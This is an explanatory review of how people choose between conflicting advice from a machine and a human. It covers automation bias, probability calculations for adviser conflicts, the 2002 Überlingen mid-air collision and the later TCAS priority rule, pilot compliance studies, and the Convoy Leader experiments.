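# When a machine and a human colleague give conflicting advice: how people choose, and why it is little studied

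## How two conflicting advisers differ from a single one

People now make many decisions with advice from both a machine and another person. A radiologist may have a colleague's reading of a scan and a computer program's, and a pilot has both an air traffic controller's instructions and an automatic collision warning. When the two disagree, the person they advise has to choose between them, and lives can depend on the choice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed its automatic warning and the other followed the controller.

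Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined for decades how people use advice from machines. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has led to many more such studies. Most involve one person and one machine. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who consult several AI systems at once, points out that this arrangement fits ordinary life poorly, because people often seek a second opinion.

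An investor might get conflicting advice about whether to buy a share. Her trading app recommends buying it, but her human financial adviser recommends against it. Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, put 804 people in a version of this position. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a similar situation, in which someone receives a recommendation from an adviser and may also consult an AI assistant before acting.

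The investor is the decision-maker, who hears both recommendations and makes the final choice. The app and the person are her advisers. If she had only one of them, she would be in a single-adviser situation, where a person has one source of advice besides her own judgement. Because she has both, she is in a dual-adviser situation. The advisers conflict when they recommend incompatible things. An adviser's reliability is the share of cases in which it is right. The decision-maker may learn it from experience, or somebody may give her a figure. Pedigree is the expertise an adviser is described as having, such as "novice" or "expert", and it may not match the adviser's record.

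### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude that may or may not lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an often-cited review, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine, so the definition covers both of the investor's advisers. Lee and See draw on a model by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, the investor may trust her app but not act on its advice because the market is about to close and her adviser is already on the telephone.

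Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people choose, and the two measures can give different results. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, found that students' trust in a human and in an automated source varied with the risk and workload they perceived, but their choices showed no significant difference. In a similar task, Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, had found that people's choices varied with risk but their stated intentions did not. Questionnaire results are therefore weak evidence of which adviser people will follow.

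Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) used the older terms, misuse and disuse, for machines. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe how a single case turned out, so an investor who sensibly follows a very good app will still over-rely on it whenever it is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the available information. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) divide the errors it causes into omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. One example is the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Users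 of the system accepted its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong. The paper also describes harm from bias against the machine in the history of the US Navy's AEGIS combat system.

### What the second adviser changes

If the investor had only the app, any disagreement would be between the app's advice and her own view, and people tend to hold on to their own views. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, showed them an AI's answer and let them decide again. The dermatologists switched in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer in 86% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*,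 found the same tendency across ten datasets on subjects ranging from colonoscopy to fake videos. When AI advice contradicted them, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and resisted it 80% of the time if it was incorrect.

People's attachment to their first answer explains much of those figures. When two advisers contradict each other, the decision-maker may have no first answer, and both recommendations come from outside. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, a French study of military pilots, therefore distinguish bias in choosing between one's own judgment and an aid from bias in choosing between two aids. The distinction matters because the usual explanation of automation bias, that people rely on a machine to avoid the work of checking, cannot by itself explain why the investor would prefer the app. Following the human adviser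 spares her just as much work. Marchand and colleagues therefore define automation bias more broadly, as basing a decision on an automated aid when a different aid or more work of one's own could have led to another decision.

Trust in one adviser also has to be compared with trust in the other. Knowing that the investor trusts her app a great deal is of little use if she trusts her adviser slightly more, and some people are trusting in general and will rate both highly. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues (2015), in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, therefore compared people's attitudes to the two advisers. They concluded that reliance may work differently with two advisers than with one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* focuses on relative influence, which is the weight a person gives to the AI compared with the adviser and with her own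 prior judgement.

On a yes/no question, the investor cannot reject one adviser's recommendation without following the other's. If she follows her human adviser and leaves the share alone, and it then rises, she has under-relied on the app and over-relied on her adviser. An experimenter who looks only at the app will record that she distrusts algorithms, but she may have nothing against them and simply be loyal to her adviser, and the experimenter cannot tell which from her choice alone.

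When there are more than two options, both advisers can be wrong. The app may favour one share and the human adviser another when the best choice is to keep the cash. Pearson and colleagues used a convoy task with three routes, and neither adviser recommended the third. In such a task, a person can reject both advisers, and if the human is wrong, the machine is not necessarily right.

The last difference concerns responsibility. Berger and colleagues observe that a human expert can answer legally and ethically for a judgement, while an algorithm cannot. The company behind the app may bear some liability, but an investor who follows her adviser and loses money can share the blame with a particular person. If she overrules the adviser and loses, she carries more of the blame alone and has to face the adviser afterwards. This gives her a reason to side with the adviser regardless of which of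 the two is more often right, and doing so can be reasonable for her even if it makes her choice less accurate.

### Three kinds of experiment

A one-adviser study, such as the one with the dermatologists, gives each participant a task and advice from a single source. It measures how far participants move from their own judgement toward the advice, and whether they move more when it is right.

A label study keeps the advice the same and changes only its stated source. Half the participants might read that an algorithm recommends buying a share, and the other half that an analyst does. Any difference between the groups shows an effect of the label. But no participant hears from both advisers, so none has to choose between them. If the two groups follow the advice equally often, the label made no difference when participants had only their own opinion to weigh against the advice. All of them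 might still side with the analyst if the analyst and the algorithm disagreed.

In a two-adviser study, each participant has a human and a machine adviser for the same decision, and the two conflict in some or all cases. Only this design lets researchers observe the conflict. Marchand and colleagues call it the dual decision aid paradigm and cite six earlier studies that used it, from 1997 to 2021. Pal and colleagues showed participants contradictory recommendations and asked how far they intended to follow each, but did not observe what they did. Lyons and Stokes found that choices changed while intentions stayed steady, which is a reason to be careful with intentions as a measure.

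### How often the machine is right when the two disagree

Judging whether people choose well between conflicting advisers requires knowing what the best choice is. For a yes/no question, this is easy to calculate. Suppose the app is right in 80% of cases and the human adviser in 70%. Suppose also that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, that each adviser is as accurate when the answer is "yes" as when it is "no", and that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

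If an app is right 80% of the time and a human adviser 70%, and they answer yes-or-no questions with independent errors, both are right in 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of cases. Only the app is right in 0.80 × 0.30 = 24%, only the human in 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%, and neither in the remaining 6%. They conflict when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 24% + 14% = 38% of cases. The app is right in 0.24/0.38 = 63% of those conflicts, and the human in only 37%. The human's accuracy is lower in conflicts than overall because conflicts exclude the cases in which both advisers are right, and those make up most of the human's successes.

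An investor who follows the app whenever it conflicts with her adviser will be right in 63% of those conflicts, which is the best she can do with this information. If she instead follows the app in a random 63% of conflicts and her adviser in the rest, she will be right in only about 53%.

The assumption that the advisers err independently is doubtful, because two advisers who read the same company report will tend to be misled by the same things. If the app is still right in 80% of cases and the human in 70%, but both are right together in 65% instead of 56%, the app alone is right in 80 − 65 = 15% of cases and the human alone in 70 − 65 = 5%.

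| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 65% |
| Only the machine right | 24% | 15% |
| Only the human right | 14% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15% |
| All conflicts | 38% | 20% |
| Machine's share of conflicts | 63% | 75% |

Conflicts are now rarer, and the app is right in 0.15/0.20 = 75% of them. The app's lead over the human is ten percentage points in both columns, the difference between 80% and 70%. Correlation makes conflicts rarer without changing this lead, so the lead is a larger share of the conflicts. The investor should still follow the app, but she can be more confident in doing so.

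Her own opinion can make a bigger difference than that. Suppose she judges such questions correctly 60% of the time, independently of both advisers, and agrees with the human here. The app is right and both people are wrong in 0.24 × 0.40 = 9.6% of all cases, while both people are right and the app is wrong in 0.14 × 0.60 = 8.4%. Her agreement with the human therefore lowers the app's chance of being right from 63% to 9.6/(9.6 + 8.4) = 53%. Had she agreed with the app, it would have risen to 72%. If she were right more than about 63% of the time, an answer she shared with the human would be more likely to be right than the app's.

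That step is easy to overdo by counting the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse what they call correlation neglect, where a person treats a recommendation as independent of what she already knows although both rest on the same evidence. In their model, which has a single AI adviser, this can make a person with a weak AI decide worse than she would with no AI. The investor could make the same mistake. If her doubts about the share come from the newspaper article that also worried her adviser, her agreement with him adds little, and the right figure stays closer to 63% than to 53%. Such overlap is probably more common with the human adviser than with the machine. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, cite earlier research in which people's decisions correlated more with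 other people's than with machines'.

Measured figures are close to the invented ones. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was right in 77% of cases. It was right and a person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse in 13%, so it was right in about 62% of disagreements. Berger and colleagues also found that a second person, who had seen neither answer, agreed with the AI in 71% of the disputed cases where it was right and in 53% of those where it was wrong. So when the second person sided with the first, the AI was right about half the time. If the second person had made independent errors and had the average accuracy of people in these data, roughly 69%, the AI would have been right in only about 42% of such cases. These sums are rough because they average over very different tasks, but it makes sense that the measured figure is higher, since cases that mislead a machine often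 mislead people too.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three people with AI models on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI systems. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 15.5%. When just one of the two was right, it was therefore Sonnet 55% of the time. This margin is much smaller than in the investor's example because the committee and Sonnet were almost equally reliable. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. The correlated column in the table corresponds to about 0.49. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated, strongly so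 in one of its two datasets.

A human adviser who uses AI is likely to share more of its errors. Shi and colleagues gave some committees suggested answers from Sonnet. On the questions Sonnet had got wrong, those committees were 20.6% accurate, against 36.7% for committees without help. Shi and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the help caused the drop. Still, if the investor's adviser consulted the same app before speaking to her, his agreement with it should reassure her less.

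To apply the benchmark, the investor needs both advisers' records on the same kind of question. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and she has no view of her own, she can choose between them by knowing only which adviser has the better record. To know how confident to be in that choice, she also needs to know how often both advisers have been right together, which she can't learn from their separate records. If she wants to include her own judgement, she has to form it before she hears either recommendation and have some idea of how good it usually is.

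She also needs the prior odds. If "yes" is the true answer in only 10% of cases, and the machine is again right 80% of the time and the human 70%, with independent errors, then the machine's "yes" against the human's "no" is right 16% of the time. Its "no" against the human's "yes" is right 94% of the time. The machine is still right in 63% of all conflicts, but that average is far off for both kinds. This matters in medical screening, where most people do not have the disease, and where a missed case and a false alarm also have very different consequences.

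With three options, the two advisers can disagree and both be wrong. This happens in 3% of all cases if the advisers are as reliable as before and still independent, and if an adviser who is wrong is equally likely to pick either wrong option. When the advisers conflict, the machine is right 59% of the time and the human 34%. In the other 7% of conflicts, the investor's best choice is the option neither adviser recommended.

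## The Überlingen collision and the rule that followed

A pilot who receives conflicting instructions may have only a few seconds to choose between them. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard, was flying near the German town of Überlingen when an air traffic controller in Zurich told its crew to descend and its automatic collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb. They descended and hit a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft, whose two pilots were also descending, on the instruction of their own system. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

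The controller's instruction reached the Tupolev before the collision-avoidance system's, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the final report of Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU). Early press accounts had disagreed about the order, which the BFU settled using the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the data stored in the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer.

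### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on board an aircraft. It sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft automatically reply with their altitude. Every second, TCAS uses the replies to calculate where each aircraft is heading and how long until it is closest.

If the predicted vertical gap is too small, the pilots first get a traffic advisory, a voice calling "traffic, traffic". Above 20,000 feet, this comes about 48 seconds before the closest approach. The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. With about 35 seconds left, they get a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and a cockpit display marks the required vertical speed. The designers assumed pilots would begin to respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS can later strengthen the advisory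 to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. At Überlingen both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet, and the Boeing's reported altitude was lower by only 25 or 50 feet. Because TCAS avoids making flight paths cross, that small difference was enough for the Boeing's crew to be told to descend.

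The controller had no part in this coordination. In 2002 controllers learned of a resolution advisory only if a pilot reported it by radio. The Tupolev crew therefore received advice from the controller and from the onboard system, and neither had information about the other's advice.

### The last fifty seconds

The Zurich controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The visual conflict alert on his radar and the main telephone system were out of service for maintenance. He had to move between two workstations to handle a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their radar and tried eleven times to telephone him, but could not get through. He needed to send the Tupolev down by 21:33:49 (UTC) to keep the required separation, but did so a minute late.

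The Tupolev had five men in the cockpit. An instructor in the right-hand seat was in command, according to the BFU, and handled the radio. The captain he was supervising sat on the left and flew the aircraft. A navigator, a flight engineer and a copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them. The crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision and had been discussing where it was.

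| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:54 | 38 | Instructor orders a descent | | Still speaking |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS: climb | TCAS: descend | Finishes speaking |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | Acknowledges the repeated instruction | Descending | Repeats the instruction |
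| 21:35:10 | 22 | Descending | TCAS: increase descent | |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | | | Describes the other aircraft's position wrongly |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | | Reports "TCAS descent" | Busy with the Airbus, does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS: increase climb | | |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev captain was already pushing the control column forward when the climb advisory sounded. "It says 'climb'," the copilot said. The instructor answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" Then the controller's second instruction interrupted them.

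Just before that instruction, the captain had pulled the column back, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. The BFU considered whether he was reacting to the climb advisory or to the copilot, and concluded that he was probably only adjusting a descent he had begun abruptly. He then pushed the column forward again, and the aircraft was soon descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute. The BFU believed that the controller's repeated instruction confirmed the two pilots in their decision to descend. Eight seconds before the collision, the copilot said again that TCAS was advising a climb.

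The version of TCAS on both aircraft could have reversed its advice, but only if the higher aircraft had moved more than 100 feet below the other. This condition was meant to stop TCAS from changing direction too often. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at nearly the same rate, and the difference in altitude stayed too small for a reversal.

### What each party knew

The Tupolev crew could see the Boeing's lights, but in the dark they could not judge its altitude or path. They knew what TCAS and the controller each recommended. They did not know that the Boeing's crew had been instructed to descend, although someone thoroughly trained on TCAS could have inferred it, because coordinated advisories send two aircraft in opposite vertical directions. While the controller was giving his last instruction, the Tupolev's navigator said that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them, which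 was a good reason not to descend.

The controller then made matters worse by reporting traffic at 36,000 feet in the "2 o'clock position", ahead and to the right, which led the instructor to search the wrong side of the sky. The Boeing was ahead and to the left, and had already descended about 400 feet.

The controller did not know about either resolution advisory. His radar picture had last updated at 21:35:12, when the Boeing still appeared to be within the normal tolerance of its assigned level. The Boeing's pilots reported their descent as soon as the radio channel was free, but by then he had turned his attention to the Airbus. He believed he had solved the problem because he had seen the Tupolev begin to descend.

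Only the Tupolev's crew had to choose between TCAS and the controller. The controller gave the Boeing's pilots no instruction, so their only advice in those seconds came from TCAS. It is therefore misleading to describe Überlingen as a case in which two crews faced the same choice and chose differently.

Russia disputed parts of this account in a dissenting statement, included in the report's appendices, which begin with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Russia argued that the Boeing's pilots, listening on the same frequency, had heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend and had a real chance to avoid the collision. It also argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the climb advisory because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. The stored TCAS data do not fit this second argument well,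 because the Tupolev was still close to 36,000 feet when the advisory came and reached 35,500 feet about 20 seconds later. The argument better explains why the crew did not change their minds after that.

Either adviser could have prevented the collision if both crews had acted on the same plan. In its own statement, Switzerland cited a simulation in which the first resolution advisories kept the aircraft safely apart, provided that both crews followed them accurately. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it by obeying the controller. Whether the Tupolev should have climbed or descended therefore depended on what the Boeing's pilots did. The investor's case and the benchmark calculation based on it are different, because whether a share rises does not depend on which adviser she follows.

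### Which instruction had priority

In 2002 the Tupolev crew's manual was unclear about whether to follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. One passage described correctly carrying out all the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an additional instrument. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. A table listed the responses to resolution advisories under the heading "Recommendation to the crew".

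International rules were little better. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but put the warning in an annex of mainly technical specifications. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Under European guidance from 1998, pilots in this exact situation were to follow TCAS, but the guidance was not legally binding on either airline. Under German rules, which applied where the aircraft met, pilots should follow resolution advisories and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, but the BFU judged these rules not clear enough.

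The Boeing's operator gave its pilots plainer instructions, based on guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and they had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course but had no simulator training, and neither had followed a real resolution advisory. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights. When two aircraft converged at the same level, Russian rules required a pilot who saw the other on his left to descend, and the Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. The BFU concluded that right-of-way rules had no practical significance in the accident, but a crew used to the Russian rule would have had another reason to find the controller's instruction to descend natural.

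Much of the confusion came from the word "backup". The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a history of the accident and its background, cites official documents from 1978 and 1985 that describe airborne collision avoidance as a backup to air traffic control. The TCAS manufacturer's guide for pilots used the same word. A backup can mean a secondary aid that gives way to the main system, or a system to rely on once the main one has failed. The US pilots' union supported the second meaning in 1992, when its representative told Congress that pilots should treat an advisory as mandatory. According to the FAA, some airlines nevertheless trained their crews to get the controller's agreement before following an advisory.

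### The findings and the later story

The BFU named two immediate causes of the accident, that the controller noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended contrary to the TCAS advisory. It listed the incomplete and contradictory rules on TCAS and the control centre's night staffing as underlying causes. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, commissioned by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, thought the investigators should have looked harder at how the Zurich centre prepared for the maintenance work. The accident has since become a story about people who trusted a human voice over a machine, but none of these causes is a general preference for human advice.

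The crew may have had such a preference, but we can't tell from the recordings, because too many other factors also favoured following the controller. He spoke first, and the crew were already expecting to have to manoeuvre. They had begun to descend by the time TCAS advised a climb, so obeying it meant reversing that manoeuvre. The controller then repeated his instruction, while the copilot who objected had no official role and was speaking to the company's chief pilot. The manual also gave great weight to the controller's instructions. If a second controller, rather than TCAS, had told the crew to climb at 21:34:56, they might still have kept descending.

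A near-collision in Japan seventeen months earlier is relevant to one of these explanations. On 31 January 2001, a Tokyo controller saw that two Japan Airlines aircraft, a climbing Boeing 747 and a DC-10 in level flight, were too close. He meant to send the DC-10 down but confused the flight numbers and told the 747 to descend. Just after the 747's crew began descending, TCAS instructed them to climb. They kept descending, and so did the DC-10's crew, whose own TCAS had told them to descend. The crews could see each other's aircraft, and shortly before the paths crossed, the 747's pilot dived under the DC-10. Seven passengers and two cabin attendants were seriously injured.

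The sequence was almost the same as at Überlingen, but the crew were not Russian and were not using the Tupolev's manual, so the peculiarities of that manual cannot be the whole explanation. The order of events is still a possible explanation, because in both cases the controller spoke first and the crew had started to descend before TCAS advised a climb. The main difference is that the Japanese crews could correct the mistake by eye at the last moment, while the crews over Lake Constance, flying at night, could not see well enough to do so until it was too late.

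### Fixing the priority in advance

Specialists had recognised the danger before the collision. In *ACAS Bulletin 1*, a Eurocontrol safety bulletin, Law (2002) urged all crews to follow resolution advisories. In the first incident the bulletin described, a controller gave an instruction opposite to the advisory. The bulletin was still being prepared when the collision happened. Japanese investigators had also spent months on recommendations to ICAO about complying with advisories, and issued them a few weeks after the collision.

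On 1 October 2002, long before its final report, the BFU recommended that ICAO give resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. *Resolution advisories* (2025), published by the Swiss regulator FOCA, restates the duty.

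The BFU argued for the rule on the grounds that a resolution advisory appears only when the normal means of separation, including the controller, have not worked well enough. The advisory is therefore evidence that the controller's plan has already failed or come too late. Even a controller who is right nearly all the time may be a poor guide in the few cases where TCAS contradicts him, so the rule doesn't depend on TCAS being generally better than controllers at managing traffic.

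Coordination is an equally strong reason for the rule, because each crew's safe choice depends on what the other crew does. A fixed rule is therefore useful even apart from the quality of the advice, just as it matters more that all drivers keep to the same side of the road than which side it is. The Tupolev's crew had no time to find out what the Boeing was doing, and they would not have needed to if everyone had followed such a rule.

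Under a rule like this, the pilot gives up the chance to correct a bad advisory, except where it plainly endangers the aircraft. The BFU accepted this because the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". That judgement concerns collisions seconds away, and it may not hold for a doctor who has time to order another test.

The rule also depends on the controller not intervening. In 2002, controllers were already instructed not to alter an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a resolution advisory, but the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs. Joint guidance from Eurocontrol and the airlines' trade association, IATA, requires crews to report immediately any advisory that takes them away from their clearance. The BFU also recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically. Aircraft transponders can now transmit them to ground stations.

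Even so, the conflict has recurred. On 10 June 2011 a controller's mistake put a Germanwings Airbus A319 and a small Hahn Air business jet on conflicting paths near Fribourg in Switzerland. TCAS instructed the jet's crew to climb. The controller then cleared them to descend, and they did, although the priority rule had been in force for more than seven years. The two aircraft passed very close. Here the TCAS advisory came before the controller's instruction, so a crew's reluctance to abandon the first instruction they received cannot explain all three incidents.

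However, these three incidents are weak evidence of how often pilots side with the controller, since they are known because they went wrong. When a crew ignores a controller and follows TCAS, the flight usually continues uneventfully and few people read the report.

### How often pilots comply

The best recent figures come from radar data in a Eurocontrol study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). It covered a year of traffic over the busiest part of Europe, more than nine million flight hours. Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and compared each aircraft's vertical speed afterwards with the speed the advisory required.

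By the stricter of the study's two methods, pilots were correctly following 37.9% of advisories after eight seconds and 55.1% after twelve. Much of the publicity has been about the eight-second figure. In *What's going on up there?*, an article about the study, Drozdowski and Michalski reported that pilots followed 38% of advisories and that in 58% of cases they did not follow the advisory or did the opposite.

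Those numbers probably overstate how often pilots disobey. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS advises a climb. If the pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react and then pulls up as the standard assumes, the aircraft will be climbing at only about 450 feet per minute after eight seconds, far short of the required 1,500. Under the second method, which allows for this, 55.0% of pilots were complying correctly after eight seconds and 53.7% after twelve. Roughly another 30% were moving in the right direction but too weakly.

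For advisories to climb or descend, the type most like those at Überlingen, correct compliance never exceeded 33% by either method. Under the second method, around 40% of responses to these advisories were in the right direction but weak, and only about 5% were in the opposite direction. Moving the opposite way, the dangerous response, is therefore much rarer than the low compliance figures suggest, but a slow or weak response also reduces the vertical gap that TCAS is meant to create.

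None of this measures how pilots choose between a controller and TCAS. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, and most of the advisories may have involved no contrary instruction. Pilots' own accounts suggest that seeing the other aircraft matters more than a controller's instructions. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, which estimated that about 11% of advisories are not followed, the most common reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it visually. A pilot who responds weakly may well believe that he has complied, which could explain the gap between 11% and the radar figures.

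There are few newer figures on how often pilots comply with resolution advisories. FOCA reported in August 2025 that these advisories had been more frequent in Switzerland since 2022, but that measures how often TCAS issues them, not how pilots respond. IATA planned to add indicators based on the second method to its safety dashboard in 2025 so that airlines could track their own crews' performance.

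### When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre

In 2002 a pilot had to switch off the autopilot and carry out a resolution advisory by hand. Some aircraft can now do this automatically. The news site 50 Sky Shades reported that the Airbus A380 and A350 can, and that the function was introduced partly out of concern about slow or wrong responses by pilots. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents it as a remedy for poor compliance, together with another function that prevents some advisories from being issued.

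With the autopilot engaged, such an aircraft begins to climb or descend without any action by the crew. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot and follow a controller's contrary instruction, but they would have to interrupt a manoeuvre in progress, whereas the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller by continuing what they were already doing. The automatic function should help most when crews hesitate to respond, and probably also in conflicts like the one at Überlingen, where the crew had seconds to undo a decision they had already made.

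The radar study cannot confirm this, because Michalski and Drozdowski grouped flights by aircraft type and not by whether the autopilot could fly the advisory. They found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft. On many aircraft, pilots must still fly the advisory by hand, and the 2003 rule then works only if the crew remember it while a controller is telling them to do the opposite.

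## The convoy experiments with a map and an intelligence officer

Pearson and colleagues begin the paper on their student experiment with the Überlingen collision, which they attribute partly to a decision to trust a human source over an automated one. The recordings from that night are not enough to establish whether the crew preferred the human source, because too many other influences favoured following the controller. In an experiment, researchers can remove such influences by giving neither adviser authority over the decision-maker and by choosing which one speaks first.

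One group of experiments uses a computer task called Convoy Leader, in which a participant must get a military convoy through a hostile city. A map on the screen favours one route and an intelligence officer recommends another. Two results from this task can both be true, although they look contradictory. Lyons and Stokes found that people followed the officer less when the routes were made more dangerous, while Pearson and colleagues found that people who perceived more danger trusted the officer more.

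### How Convoy Leader works

Lyons, Stokes and colleagues introduced the task at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *Trust and decision-making* (2009). They thought research on trust had concentrated on machines and neglected how people who work at a distance come to trust each other. They were mainly interested in the human adviser, and planned to compare four ways of delivering his advice: a calm video, an emotional video, sound alone and a text chat.

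The participant chooses from three routes. The map marks enemy territory and the places where improvised explosive devices (IEDs), or homemade bombs, have appeared. One route has the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it. In the 2009 design, participants also saw practical details of each route, such as the fuel it required.

The officer then recommends a different route, using information he obtained separately. In Pearson and colleagues' version, he spent about 30 seconds explaining his recommendation on video. Neither he nor the map favours the third route. The participant picks one of the three, and the researchers treat that choice as reliance on whichever adviser favoured it.

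The officer names a route, whereas participants have to compare the routes on the map and work out which looks safest. Pearson and colleagues conceded that although the map had a clear answer, "it was not true automation" because it did not take over the task.

This makes the choices hard to interpret. Someone who takes the route with the fewest bomb sites may trust the machine, or she may trust her own reading of the evidence. She might well have chosen the same route from a paper map. The task is therefore partly a conflict between the officer and the participant's own judgement, and people tend to favour their own judgement over advice. The Tupolev's crew, by contrast, could not inspect the calculation behind the TCAS instruction to climb.

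### More danger on the routes

In Lyons and Stokes's experiment, 40 people chose routes in scenarios with low, moderate and high risk of attack. They followed the officer less when the risk was high, although their stated intentions to rely on him or on the map did not differ. Lyons and Stokes thought the change in behaviour suggested that people relied more on the automation.

That is a reasonable reading, but some of them may have switched to the third route and not to the map's.

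A more serious problem is that changing the risk probably also changed the advice. The 2009 plan was to raise the danger by adding bombs and moving the enemy forces, both of which appear on the map. Suppose that in the low-risk scenario the officer's route has two past bomb sites and the map's route has one, while in the high-risk scenario they have ten and five. A participant might accept one extra bomb site on the officer's word, since he may know something the map does not show, but not five. She would then switch to the map because the evidence against the officer's advice was stronger, even if her general attitude to machines had not changed.

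*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, a study with a single automated aid, used money to raise the stakes without changing the advice. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with the aid's help. The aid was sometimes wrong, and they could pay a small penalty to check its advice with a calculator. When a decision carried more risk, they checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice.

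If people also check more carefully in Convoy Leader when the danger rises, they will check the map, because they cannot examine the officer's sources. That would lead more of them to follow the map over the officer even if they trusted automation no more than before.

The danger in Convoy Leader is also imaginary. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, defines risk in the standard way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and notes that many simulator studies pay participants by performance so that they have something to lose. Adding bombs to the map makes an attack on the convoy more likely, but the severity for the participant stays at zero. In the later experiment, the students earned their course credit just for taking part.

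### What the students reported

Pearson and colleagues gave the task to 126 undergraduates with an average age of 19, most of them from political science courses. Each student took part online and made a single decision. Some saw the map and the officer together, some saw the map first and others saw the officer first. After choosing a route, they answered questionnaires on their trust in the officer and in the map, how much work the task had been and how risky the situation seemed. They had already answered ten questions about how trusting they were in general.

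The analysis used multiple regression, which estimates how a score varies with one factor while holding others constant. Perceived risk predicted trust in the officer with a standardised coefficient (β) of .20. If two students were equally trusting in general, but one perceived risk as one standard deviation higher (a measure of the typical spread of scores), that student would on average trust the officer more by a fifth of a standard deviation. Workload predicted trust in the map with a β of −.23, so students who found the task harder trusted the map less.

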